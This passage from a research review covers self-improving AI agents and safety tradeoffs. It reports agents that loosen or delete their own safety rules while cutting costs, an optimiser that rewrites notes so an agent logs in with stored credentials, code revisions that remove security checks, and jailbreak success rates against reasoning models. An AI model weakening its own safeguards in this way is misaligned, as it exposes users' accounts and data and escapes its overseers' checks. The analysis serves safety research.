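| Runs 120 harm tests on each new harness | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Tests the new harness with each safeguard removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Paired | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

A gate that ran 120 harm tests prevented immediate danger, but one more deletion could have made five of the six final harnesses dangerous. In a version of the operations service where each trap had exactly one safeguard, the same gate rejected all 23 deletions that the greedy rule would have accepted, because each one exposed harm that the test could measure. A large harm test can therefore protect a safeguard that works alone but miss the loss of one that overlaps with others.

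Semantic floors, which Kumar, Talreja and Jha proposed in 2026 for agents that edit their own safety rules, have the same weakness. An edited rule might still be present in the text but no longer work, so a semantic floor tests whether it behaves like a reference version. This improves on searching for the rule's wording, but a masked deletion passes because the agent still behaves safely.

So and colleagues used earlier measurements, without running new loops, to project what would happen in AppWorld if a gate required only that each new harness remain protected. Under DeepSeek, the harness never became unsafe, but its average redundancy fell to 1.09 after eight generations and 1.00 after 64. By then, the projected misuse rate under Qwen3-30B was 34 per cent.

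### Edits that nobody planted

Planting a deletion in every generation shows how gates respond, but not how often agents remove safeguards without prompting. In another 18 loops, DeepSeek wrote its own edits after the researchers asked it to make the harness cheaper to run. It rarely deleted a whole safeguard and more often loosened the wording. One rewrite told the agent to check the account only if it was unsure who owned the note. When it was the only safeguard, this version led to misuse in 63 per cent of trap runs, compared with 38 per cent for the original check.

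Across these loops, the agents adopted ten edits to safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. On average, the edits raised success on fresh tasks by 7.5 points over the versions they replaced. Unlike most of the planted deletions in AppWorld, these edits brought a real benefit, so a more accurate performance test would not have justified rejecting them.

An edit can also weaken protection without changing the safety rules. The researchers ran the prompt optimiser GEPA three times and scored it only on task success. All three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word, but in two of them GEPA had rewritten the notes to instruct the agent to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still obeyed the rules. Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one of these harnesses and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the starting harness. These numbers are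 too small to show how often this happens.

There is more evidence from software, where developers often ask a language model to improve the same program several times. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) started with ten secure programs and had GPT-4o revise each one ten times under four kinds of request. The number of critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6 per cent after five rounds. In one case, the model was asked to make a program faster and in the first round removed a check on the size of the data. Requests for new features produced 158 vulnerabilities in total, and requests for better security produced 38. The researchers accepted every revision, so an acceptance bar could not have caused the decline in security.

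In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) added gates to this process. In their first experiment, 43.7 per cent of GPT-4o's revision chains had more vulnerabilities after ten rounds than at the start. They then tested GPT-5-Nano with a security scanner that rejected any revision with new vulnerabilities. The share of chains in which the scanner found more serious vulnerabilities at the end than at the start fell from 11.5 per cent to zero.

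The scanner, however, looked for known patterns of bad code and could not detect missing protection. In one piece of ordinary software, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that checked users' input. Two common scanners missed this masked deletion because a second defence against the same kind of attack remained.

A separate AI reviewer found such hidden losses in 12 of 96 chains without a gate (12.5 per cent) and 20 of 96 with the scanner (20.8 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model took a passed scan as proof of safety and attempted larger rewrites. Their data give this explanation little support, since the total amount of rewriting was almost the same with and without the scanner. The experiment is only weak evidence that the scanner makes the loss worse, though it is good evidence that a scanner can miss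 lost protection.

### Ways to keep the safeguards

The simplest remedy is to stop the agent from editing safety text. In four AppWorld loops where DeepSeek could rewrite the rest of the harness, this restriction preserved all the safeguards. The final harnesses solved 72.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 60 per cent for greedy loops without the restriction. Misuse was zero with DeepSeek and 1.9 per cent with Qwen3-30B. But one loop added advice elsewhere in the harness not to use steps on extra account checks. Freezing the credential rules would not have stopped GEPA's harmful edits either, because GEPA left those rules unchanged.

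Freezing a safeguard can preserve most task success if developers know which safeguard matters most. In the three-step version of the operations service, So and colleagues froze only the rule to ask the owner. All six loops stayed protected while dropping the other rules that lowered task success. Final task success was 95 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for greedy loops, and keeping all four safeguards would have left it at 27 per cent. The drawback is that the frozen rule becomes the agent's only safeguard.

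An alternative is to remove each safeguard in turn and test whether the rest still prevent harm. If every test passes, at least two safeguards must fail before the harness becomes unprotected. In AppWorld, this method kept every loop protected without lowering task success compared with the greedy gate. It also protected every loop in the three-step operations service, but only by keeping three safeguards that reduced task success by 35 points.

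The test's reliability depends on its sample size. The researchers used 30 trap runs for each removed safeguard and allowed at most one case of misuse. A harness with a true misuse rate of 10 per cent passes 18 per cent of the time, which helps explain why four of the six final AppWorld harnesses had a redundancy of only one. Because the test removes whole safeguards, it also reveals little about their wording. When DeepSeek wrote its own edits, the test let the matching rule weaken in all three loops.

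Having another AI model review the edits has different weaknesses. A judge model asked to flag weakened safeguards would have blocked all seven edits the loops had adopted that relaxed safeguards. But on GEPA's edits to the credential rules, only two of its 17 alarms were correct, and it missed the change to the notes that caused the misuse.

Chen and colleagues combined several of these ideas for software. Their system identifies functions and patterns that protect a program, then rejects revisions that remove the most important ones. It also runs the program's tests, scans for vulnerabilities and limits the size of each change. Hidden losses fell to 2.1 per cent of chains, but the system rejected 39 per cent of proposed revisions and completed 77 per cent of the requested tasks, compared with 100 per cent without protection. Much of the benefit appears to come from checking whether protective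 code is still there, since using only the tests and the scanner left hidden losses in 12.5 per cent of chains, no fewer than without protection.

The number of combinations to check rises quickly as a harness grows. With four safeguards, a developer needs four tests to cover the loss of any one and six to cover the loss of any two. With 20 safeguards, those numbers rise to 20 and 190. Combinations of new instructions or tools can also be dangerous. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) found 43 pairs of harness updates that were safe separately but unsafe together, and 18 sets of three that were unsafe only when all three were present. Its method reduces the number of checks by mapping which parts of the harness interact and, after an update, re-examining only the parts connected to the change.

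## When a higher performance target uses up a safety allowance

Keeping every safeguard can greatly reduce performance, as it did in the three-step operations service. A developer who demands high performance there also limits how safe the agent can be. One response is to maximize performance under an explicit constraint that safety must not fall below a stated minimum. A higher performance target can then use up the safety margin above that minimum.

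### The best safety left at each target

Let M(b) be the highest safety among available systems whose performance is at least b. M(b) can't increase as b rises, because a higher target can only rule out systems. The curve of M(b) is called the frontier, and a developer's maximum slack at target b is M(b) minus the minimum safety required.

The slope of the frontier is the safety lost for each extra unit of required performance. To find it, replace the hard target with a price λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and look for the system that maximises

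safety + λ × (performance − b),

with λ just high enough that the best system meets the target. If b rises by a small amount, this total falls by λ times that amount. The best system also changes slightly, but it was already the best, so the change has almost no further effect on the total. Where the frontier is smooth, therefore,

slope of M at b = −λ.

Economists call λ a shadow price. It is zero if the safest system already exceeds the target, and raising the target then costs nothing.

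Suppose the frontier is a quarter circle, M(b) = √(1 − b²), and the minimum safety is 0.6. The last two columns of the table are for a better training method that increases the frontier's radius to 1.1.

| Performance target b | Best safety | Slack | Shadow price | Best safety, better method | Slack, better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
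| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.755 | 0.155 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | below the minimum | 2.06 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Raising the target from 0.50 to 0.51 reduces safety by about 0.006, while raising it from 0.79 to 0.80 reduces safety by about 0.013. A developer who expects the next increase to reduce safety only as much as earlier ones did will underestimate the loss.

A better method can also hide the safety lost to a higher performance target. If the target rises from 0.7 to 0.8 while the method improves, safety goes up from 0.71 to 0.755, and the higher target seems to have done no harm. But the better method could have reached a safety of 0.85 at the old target, so raising the target lowered safety by about 0.09. The opposite mistake is to blame a higher target for a loss caused by poor training. A badly trained system lies inside the frontier, so its safety can fall without any gain in performance.

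### Safe RLHF and its successors

Constrained training usually fixes the safety limit and maximises performance. The multiplier is then the performance lost per unit of safety gained. It is 0.75 (the reciprocal of 1.33) at the point where performance is 0.8 and safety is 0.6. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as often the most practical way to train under a constraint.

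In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models. They asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because a detailed answer to a dangerous request can be both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They also trained the cost model on labels marking each response as harmful or harmless, so that a cost above zero means the response is harmful.

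The original goal was a cost of at most zero for every response. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so the researchers limited the average instead:

average cost + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d demands a safer average. Training alternates between two updates. One adjusts the model to earn more reward minus λ times the cost, and the other adjusts λ according to a moving average of recent costs. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives a common form of the second update:

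new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − limit)),

where η sets the size of the step. With a limit of 0, a λ of 1 and an η of 0.1, an average cost of 2 raises λ to 1.2, and an average cost of −2 lowers it to 0.8.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B and added prompts from deliberate attacks starting in the second round. Harmful responses to their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. Seven versions with a fixed weight on cost, from 0.01 to 100, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness less well. By the third round the model was safe enough that training mainly maintained its harmlessness and raised its helpfulness.

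Later methods changed how training enforces the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* allows for error in the measured average. It adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost during training, so the model is trained to a stricter limit than it has to meet in the final test. With Llama 3.2-3B, this method met all five limits tested, while Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single run. In 30 further runs with a smaller model, the newer method never returned an unsafe model. That is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10 per cent, the rate the method was set to allow.

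*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. This avoids having to tune a moving multiplier, but the penalty must be at least as large as the shadow price to enforce the limit. In the quarter-circle example, a penalty of 0.75 per unit of missing safety keeps safety at the minimum of 0.6. With a penalty of 0.5, the optimiser does best by letting safety fall to 0.45. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps Safe RLHF's constraint and an adaptive multiplier but caps the multiplier, so it could fail in the same way if the cap is too low.

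*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises other successors, including SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs as well as its average. The paper's own method does not change the model's weights and applies the tradeoff while the model writes its reply.

### Why training spends the slack

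All the methods that enforce only a threshold share one property: safety beyond the threshold earns nothing. Under a fixed penalty, the penalty is zero there. In Safe RLHF, λ falls whenever the average cost is below the limit, so helpfulness counts for more until the cost climbs back. At the optimum,

λ × slack = 0.

Either the slack is gone, or λ is zero and the extra safety costs no performance. Slack survives only where it is free.

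In the quarter-circle example, maximising performance subject to a minimum safety of 0.6 gives a performance of 0.8 and no slack. The better method raises performance to 0.92 but still leaves no slack. The slack of 0.155 in the table remains only if developers hold the performance target at 0.8 and use the improvement for safety. A target that rises to whatever the newest method can reach would use up the slack from every improvement. Anchoring the limit on safety loss to the starting version stops losses from compounding, but training can still use up the whole tolerance.

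Dai and colleagues consider this behaviour a strength, because a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. The argument is sound if the limit is in the right place and the cost model is accurate. But a system exactly on its limit has no protection against a mistake in either. If the safety score is 0.1 too generous, a system with a slack of 0.155 is still above the minimum, and one with no slack is below it. Developers who want a reserve have to set a stricter limit. In the original example, requiring 0.7 instead of 0.6 would lower the best performance from 0.8 to 0.71.

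### What an average limit can hide

A limit on average cost lets many very safe responses make up for a few disastrous ones. Suppose 99 per cent of responses are harmless, with a cost of −1 each, and 1 per cent are disastrous, with a cost of 50 each. The average is −0.49, which is within a limit of zero. The share of disastrous responses could almost double, to 1.96 per cent, before the average reached the limit. If training then made the harmless responses look safer, with a cost of −2 each, the limit would allow 3.8 per cent of responses to be disastrous.

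Being more certain of the average cost hardly helps. With 4,000 test prompts and 90 per cent confidence, the high-confidence method's final test adds only about 0.02 standard deviations to the measured cost, or 0.10 in this example, and the model still passes easily. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* acknowledges that its limit holds only on average, and argues that a limit on every response would make training brittle.

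A compromise is to limit the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the example, the worst 5 per cent of responses have an average cost of 9.2. An update based on the overall average of −0.49 would lower λ, while one based on the worst 5 per cent would raise it. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* proves that the CVaR update raises λ at least as much as the average-based update, or lowers it no faster. The drawback is that CVaR relies on few observations, only ten when it uses the worst 1 per cent of 1,000 responses.

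### Reasoning training that lowered safety

The frontier describes what is possible, but experiments are needed to show whether real training reaches it. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, are the best-studied case.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL with R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built on it. On Hades, a benchmark of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), attacks succeeded 19.13 per cent of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69.07 per cent against R1-Onevision. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) found a similar gap between the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and an ordinary chat model of the same size, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On questions about deception, the reasoning model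 scored 0.35 for safety and the chat model 0.91. These two models had different training histories, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Qwen3-8B allows a cleaner comparison because it can answer with or without a chain of thought using the same weights. Switching the reasoning on lowered its score on the same questions from 0.90 to 0.71.

The effect of training on safety seems to depend heavily on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model earns a reward only when an automatic check confirms its answer. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested models before and after such training on 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR but rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate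 written examples of reasoning.

On the largest collection, with 1,000 prompts, most of the improvement in the average came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model whose harmful rate fell from 62.6 per cent to 52.6 and 38.0 per cent in two RLVR versions. The rate rose by 0.6 to 5.8 points in the other four comparisons. Only the largest of these increases is clearly more than noise, but it occurred in the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which went from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent. Two models trained by imitation from the same starting version reached 27.5 and 50.3 per cent, so RLVR weakened the guardrails far less in this model but still weakened them. Cho and colleagues also describe the reasoning gains from their own RLVR training as modest at most, and they did not compare the two kinds of training at equal reasoning ability.

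In their theory, training makes each way of answering more common the more often it succeeds, without scoring safety, so average safety should stay the same if it is independent of success. The theory doesn't establish whether real models meet that condition, and when they don't, it puts only a weak limit on how far safety can fall. If training takes a model from solving half of its problems to solving all of them, safety could fall from 1 to 0 without exceeding that limit. The decline in safety that Shao and colleagues recorded in Absolute Zero, where a program also checks the answers, suggests that safety isn't always independent of success.

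Cho et al. and Jia et al. measured average safety on fixed sets of harmful prompts. Ghosal et al. used jailbreaks, a harder test, but also reported the average success rate. None of these averages measures how close a model came to failing on the prompts it handled safely.

### Safety training that lowered reasoning

The opposite loss, called the safety tax, is the drop in reasoning ability when developers make a reasoning model safer, and it can be very large. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the reasoning model s1.1-7B on three sets of safety examples. They then repeated the training with versions of the same examples that the model had rewritten in its own words. In the table, reasoning is the average accuracy on four benchmarks of science, mathematics and general knowledge, and safety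 is the average share of safe responses on three other benchmarks.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, rewritten examples | Safety, original examples | Safety, rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Before any safety training, the model scored 57.8 per cent for reasoning and 38.3 per cent for safety. Training it on safety examples written by other models or people lowered its reasoning score. Much of this loss came from the examples' style, because imitating it pulled the model away from the way it normally reasons. Rewriting the examples recovered much of the loss, but at least 9 points of it remained in every case.

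The safety averages also depend on which benchmarks are used. After training on R1-ACT, the model averaged 98.4 per cent for safety on the three benchmarks in the table, but it gave harmful responses to 40 per cent of prompts from a fourth, BeaverTails. Rewriting the examples did not change that figure.

### Paying less for safety

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had the model write its safety examples from scratch. They told it that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, collected its reasoning, and kept the responses that a separate safety classifier accepted. They then trained the model to give such responses without the instruction. On Qwen3-0.6B, the average of three harmful-response rates and one needless-refusal rate fell from 48.2 to 29.7 per cent, while its reasoning score fell only from 45.0 to 44.0 per cent.

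Their explanation uses the KL divergence. Suppose a share α of the model's natural responses to a prompt would pass the classifier. Any set of training responses that all pass must then differ from the model's natural behaviour by

ln(1/α) + an extra distance,

and the extra distance is zero only if the responses come from the model's own accepted ones in their natural proportions. The first term is the ln(1/q) of an ordinary filter, and responses from another model usually add some extra distance. The refusal instruction also adds some distance, because it changes which safe responses the model prefers, but without it the model might produce too few safe responses to learn from. A smaller distance doesn't guarantee better reasoning, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

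*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces another part of the tax to fine-tuning on fixed examples, which gives every word equal weight even though a model largely decides whether to refuse in its first few words. In the paper's method, the model being trained writes its own response. A frozen copy, which also sees an instruction to be safe, acts as the teacher by providing its probabilities for each next word. Training moves the model towards those probabilities, so almost nothing changes where the two already agree. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a similar setup with harmless phrases and saw safety collapse, but in their setup each updated model became the next teacher.

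Fu and colleagues' method beat their reproduction of ThinkSafe by an average of 4.0 points on safety and 3.0 on reasoning across five models of up to 8 billion parameters. Compared with the models before safety training, ThinkSafe lowered reasoning scores by an average of about 3.5 points, and Fu and colleagues' method lowered them by 0.4. With their method, reasoning scores rose for two models and fell for three, by as much as 3.7 points.

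This study also comes closest to measuring a margin. Besides the average success rate of jailbreaks, Fu and colleagues counted how many of 159 harmful behaviours at least one attempt could produce. For Qwen3-8B after training, human-written jailbreaks succeeded only 0.7 per cent of the time, but at least one attempt succeeded for 61.6 per cent of the behaviours. For the ThinkSafe version, the figures were 1.4 and 90.6 per cent. The average success rates therefore differed by less than 1 point, while the share of behaviours for which the model resisted every attempt differed by 29 points. Against PAIR, an attack that keeps revising its prompts, the new method did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

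Jia and colleagues tested reinforcement learning as another alternative to imitation, training models on the prompts from STAR-1 and using a reward model to score the models' responses. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved from 0.37 to 0.78 on the AttaQ safety benchmark, and from 46.3 to 49.5 per cent on the mathematics competition AIME 2024. Imitating the STAR-1 examples gave almost the same AttaQ score, 0.76, but lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 49.2 to 47.5 per cent, while reinforcement learning left it at 49.7. The advantage was less clear for Qwen3-8B, which lost about a point on the science questions under reinforcement learning and none under imitation. The AIME gains are also uncertain, because the competition has only 30 problems. All the safety scores are averages, and the researchers did not test targeted attacks.

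Some of the lost safety can be recovered without any training. Ghosal and colleagues monitored R1-Onevision's reasoning and inserted the words "Wait, think safely" whenever a step scored below a safety threshold. The attack success rate on the Hades benchmark fell from 69.07 to 5.65 per cent, while accuracy on a visual mathematics test fell only from 65.2 to 65.0 per cent. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. Generating up to 20 candidates for the next step and keeping the safest instead did not reach the threshold, because the model almost never produced a safe candidate under attack. The method deliberately aims no higher than the threshold, and GPT-4 judged only about 90 per cent of responses above it to be safe.

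### Whether the tradeoff is inherent

When a new method improves both safety and reasoning, the old method must have been inside the frontier. Most of the safety tax in these studies was avoidable in this sense. The results don't show the shadow price, because none of the researchers trained one model to several performance targets and measured the best safety achievable at each.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate avoidable conflict between safety and reasoning from the rest. At every training step, one direction of change improves safety fastest and another improves reasoning fastest. If the two point partly against each other, a step towards safety weakens reasoning somewhat. The method removes the part of the safety direction that opposes the reasoning direction. For example, if the reasoning direction is (1, 0) and the safety direction is (−0.6, 0.8), the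 method changes the safety direction to (0, 0.8), which no longer reduces reasoning and keeps 80 per cent of its original length. Sun and colleagues report that this made models of 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters safer without loss of general reasoning.

The correction holds only for small steps and for the kinds of reasoning in the training data. It also can't take a model beyond the frontier. At the frontier, the two directions are exactly opposed, as (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0) are, so removing the opposing part leaves nothing.

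A model can solve mathematics problems and still refuse dangerous requests. The two tasks interfere mainly because the same weights handle both, and better training can reduce that interference. The conflict is harder to avoid when the same request could come from either a student or an attacker. Fu and colleagues' method cut Qwen3-1.7B's average harmful rate from 13.8 per cent under ThinkSafe to 3.9 per cent, but refusals on one set of harmless prompts rose from 7.6 to 20.8 per cent.

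A tradeoff that no training method could remove may still depend on the resources available. In the operations service, allowing one extra step per task eliminated the tradeoff.

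## How to test whether the rising bar causes the loss

To test whether a rising bar itself lowers safety, researchers would have to vary the bar while keeping the rest of training the same. No published study seems to have randomised the threshold schedule and measured safety as the outcome. The closest experiments, by So and colleagues, compared different gate rules, none of which followed a rising schedule.

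### Three ways to set the bar

The experiment could start from one safety-trained model and a task with graded scores, since a schedule of thresholds has no effect on pass-or-fail scores. Each run would have five rounds. In every round the model writes 20,000 replies, a reward model scores them, and the researchers train on 1,000 replies drawn at random from those that clear the bar. They would assign each run at random to one of three arms:

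- a fixed bar, which half of the replies clear in the first round
- a rising schedule, which raises the threshold every round by a planned amount
- a constant acceptance share, which keeps the same percentage of replies every round

Of the three, only the rising schedule can outpace the model's improvement and so become stricter.

A rising schedule may also apply more selection in total than a constant one, which would confuse the comparison. Suppose it accepts 50, 40, 20, 10 and 5 per cent of replies over the five rounds. The product of these shares is 0.0002, so a harm could become at most 5,000 times as common. A constant-share arm that accepts about 18 per cent every round has nearly the same limit, so a difference between the two arms would come from when the selection happened.

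Three additions would make the results easier to interpret. Slow and fast versions of the rising schedule would show whether a faster rise does more damage. A bar that is high from the start would separate the effect of a high bar from the effect of raising it. An arm that trains on 1,000 random replies would show what the same amount of fine-tuning does without a bar.

Every arm needs to draw the same number of replies because a strict filter otherwise leaves less training data. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Phantom Gains* when they compared self-training with learning from a stronger model. Under the original protocols, one method kept 50 examples per round and the other kept 247, from different sets of problems. They therefore gave every method the same problems and kept roughly 220 to 250 examples in the first round.

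They also gave a frozen, untrained copy of the model the same tests as the trained ones. With one answer per problem, this copy seemed to lose nine mathematics problems and gain six between two tests, mostly because the server batched requests differently. With 128 answers per problem, it lost one and gained none. A frozen copy would similarly show how much apparent safety loss comes from measurement alone.

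### Matching performance and distance

After the same number of updates, the arms will probably differ in performance as well as safety. The researchers should therefore save many versions of each model during training and compare the safety of versions that perform equally well on held-out tasks, such as the first version from each run to solve 70 per cent of them. They should confirm that level on different tasks, because luck has probably inflated the first score to reach 70 per cent on a noisy test.

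Some runs may never reach the target, and dropping them would bias the comparison if one arm has more failures than another. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) measured how much training a model needs to reach a set level, and treated each unfinished run as evidence that the model needs at least as much training as it received. In a safety experiment, researchers could report how many runs fell short and how safe those models were at the end.

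Matching on performance also weakens the benefit of randomisation. A run with a strict bar might reach 70 per cent after three rounds and a run with a fixed bar after five, so the second model has had more training. The comparison still shows which way of reaching 70 per cent reduces safety more, but not whether the bar or the extra training caused the difference. Also comparing the arms after equal numbers of updates would help to separate the two effects.

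A third comparison would match models by their KL distance from the starting model. If the rising-bar models are less safe at equal performance but equally safe at equal distance, that would suggest that the bar does harm by moving the model further for the same gain, and that limiting the distance might help. The researchers should measure distance on ordinary prompts. On harmful prompts, a model that stops refusing has moved a long way for that reason alone, so matching on distance there could hide the safety loss.

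### What each result would mean

Training can also damage safety for reasons unrelated to the bar. *GR-SAP* (2026) reports that harmful responses increased steadily as several models learned ordinary tasks such as mathematics, but increased much less when the training data included some safety examples. The safety training method also matters. Using the same training prompts, Lee and colleagues found an average harm rate of 4.5 per cent with their own method and 11.5 per cent with a rival method.

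The experiment should therefore run each arm with at least two safety-training methods. The table gives invented harm rates at equal performance for a model whose harm rate starts at 1 per cent.

| Fixed bar | Slow rise | Fast rise | Fast rise, other safety method | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 3% | The rising bar |
| 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | The level of performance |
| 3% | 3% | 3% | 1% | The original safety method |
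| 1% | 2% | 3% | 1% | The rising bar, but only with the original method |

The steady increase from left to right in the top row is a dose-response relationship, and it is the strongest evidence that the rising bar causes the loss. A single difference between two arms is less convincing because a quirk of one schedule could produce it.

Equal safety losses at equal performance suggest that the performance itself reduces safety, however the model achieved it. But if the harm rate in the arm trained on random replies also rose to 3 per cent while its performance stayed the same, fine-tuning alone would be enough to explain the loss.

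If another safety method removes the loss at the same performance, the loss was avoidable, but the rising bar may still have helped cause it. In the bottom row, a faster rise did more harm under the original method, so developers could fix the problem by changing either the method or the schedule.

### What to measure

Researchers should test every version that users would receive, and test each category of behaviour separately. In Hamm and Zhang's prompt-editing experiment, every category that suffered a serious loss had recovered by the final prompt. Safety can also change quickly. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models stayed stable for several training steps and then failed rapidly, and one in which refusals dropped sharply within five steps.

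The training signal may give no warning of such a collapse. In one of Xu and colleagues' runs, a model learned from the majority vote among its own answers. Between two updates, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9 to 85.1 per cent, while the share of the model's test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47 to 96 per cent.

Testing many versions and categories produces false alarms. Ten versions and six categories make 60 comparisons, and about three of them would pass a 5 per cent significance test by chance. Researchers should name one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as supporting evidence.

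They should also count rare, severe failures separately, because an average can hide them. Even if a model causes no severe failures in 600 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as 0.5 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Because ordinary tests miss lost redundancy, the researchers should repeat them with one safeguard removed at a time. For self-editing agents, they should also put another model in the final harness, which exposed lost protection in So and colleagues' experiments. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which models were trained with a safety guardrail and then evaluated without it. The method with the highest average training reward, 0.855 compared with 0.793 and 0.784 for two others, brought no improvement without the guardrail. That method had trained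 on 1,000 prompts and the others on 30, so the comparison between methods is rough, but its high reward clearly depended on the guardrail.

### The effort needed to undo safety training

Two models may refuse the same share of harmful requests even though one would lose its safety training much more easily. Recent studies measure this difference by how much effort it takes to make a model fail.

One measure is the computing power an attacker needs. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) recorded how much computation different attacks used before they succeeded on half of a set of harmful requests. They tested one model family, Tülu 3, after each stage of its training. The model was hardest to attack after learning from written examples and became easier to attack after two later stages, preference training and reinforcement learning. A rising bar might cause this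 kind of decline, but the stages differed in many ways, and the researchers did not vary an acceptance bar.

Other measures change the model itself. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) switches off parts of the network until refusals fall by a set amount. The budget needed was 43.7 times as large with an alignment method that spreads safety across the network.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how many tokens (roughly, words) of fine-tuning a model needed to regain medical knowledge. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. A model with about 1 billion parameters that had never seen most medical documents needed 0.10 million tokens to predict medical text as well as an ordinary model. When the researchers had also trained it against medical text at regular intervals, it needed 2.09 million. When they removed the knowledge only after training, the model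 needed 0.15 million. These figures are for knowledge, and a habit of refusing may be easier or harder to undo.

Such numbers are hard to compare between studies. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, thousands of times more than Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed to recover, but the two studies used different models, data and definitions of recovery. The proposed experiment would have to use the same procedure for every arm.

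The tester's skill also matters. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while the best defences lasted only several hundred steps in outside tests. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each attack and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 10 per cent. The worst harm score was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for all 21 models, including five with special defences.

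A worst-case score like this would not help much in comparing bars, because every arm would probably score near the top of the scale. The arms could still differ in how much fine-tuning they need to get there. Researchers could copy each saved model, fine-tune the copy on a standard dataset, and record how many tokens it takes for the harm rate to pass 20 per cent. They should try the same range of fine-tuning settings in each arm and use the lowest token count. Suppose the starting model takes 2 million tokens, the fixed-bar models take 1.8 million and the rising-bar models take 0.5 million, although all of them give harmful responses 1 per cent of the time before fine-tuning. The rising bar would then have reduced a safety margin that the initial harm rate did not measure.

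A second version of this test should use harmless data. Hossain and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning also raised harm scores, and a self-improvement loop fine-tunes its model in every round.

### How many runs the experiment needs

If p₁ and p₂ are the harm rates in two arms, the number of independent trials needed in each arm is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

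Here z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Telling a harm rate of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent takes 6.18 × 0.039 ÷ 0.0004, or about 600, trials per arm. On average, one arm would then produce 6 harmful responses and the other 18. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that the bar makes models safer, needs about 765 trials per arm.

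Six hundred prompts given to one trained model are not 600 independent trials, because anything unusual about that training run affects all of them. The unit of analysis is the run. If each run answers m prompts and the correlation between outcomes within a run is ρ, the number of trials has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 600 prompts per run, each arm needs about 4,200 trials, or 7 runs, if ρ is 0.01, and about 31 runs if ρ is 0.05. Adding prompts hardly helps, since even an unlimited number per run would only reduce these requirements to about 6 and 30 runs. At an average harm rate of 2 per cent, even correlations this low mean that true rates differ between runs with standard deviations of 1.4 and 3.1 percentage points respectively.

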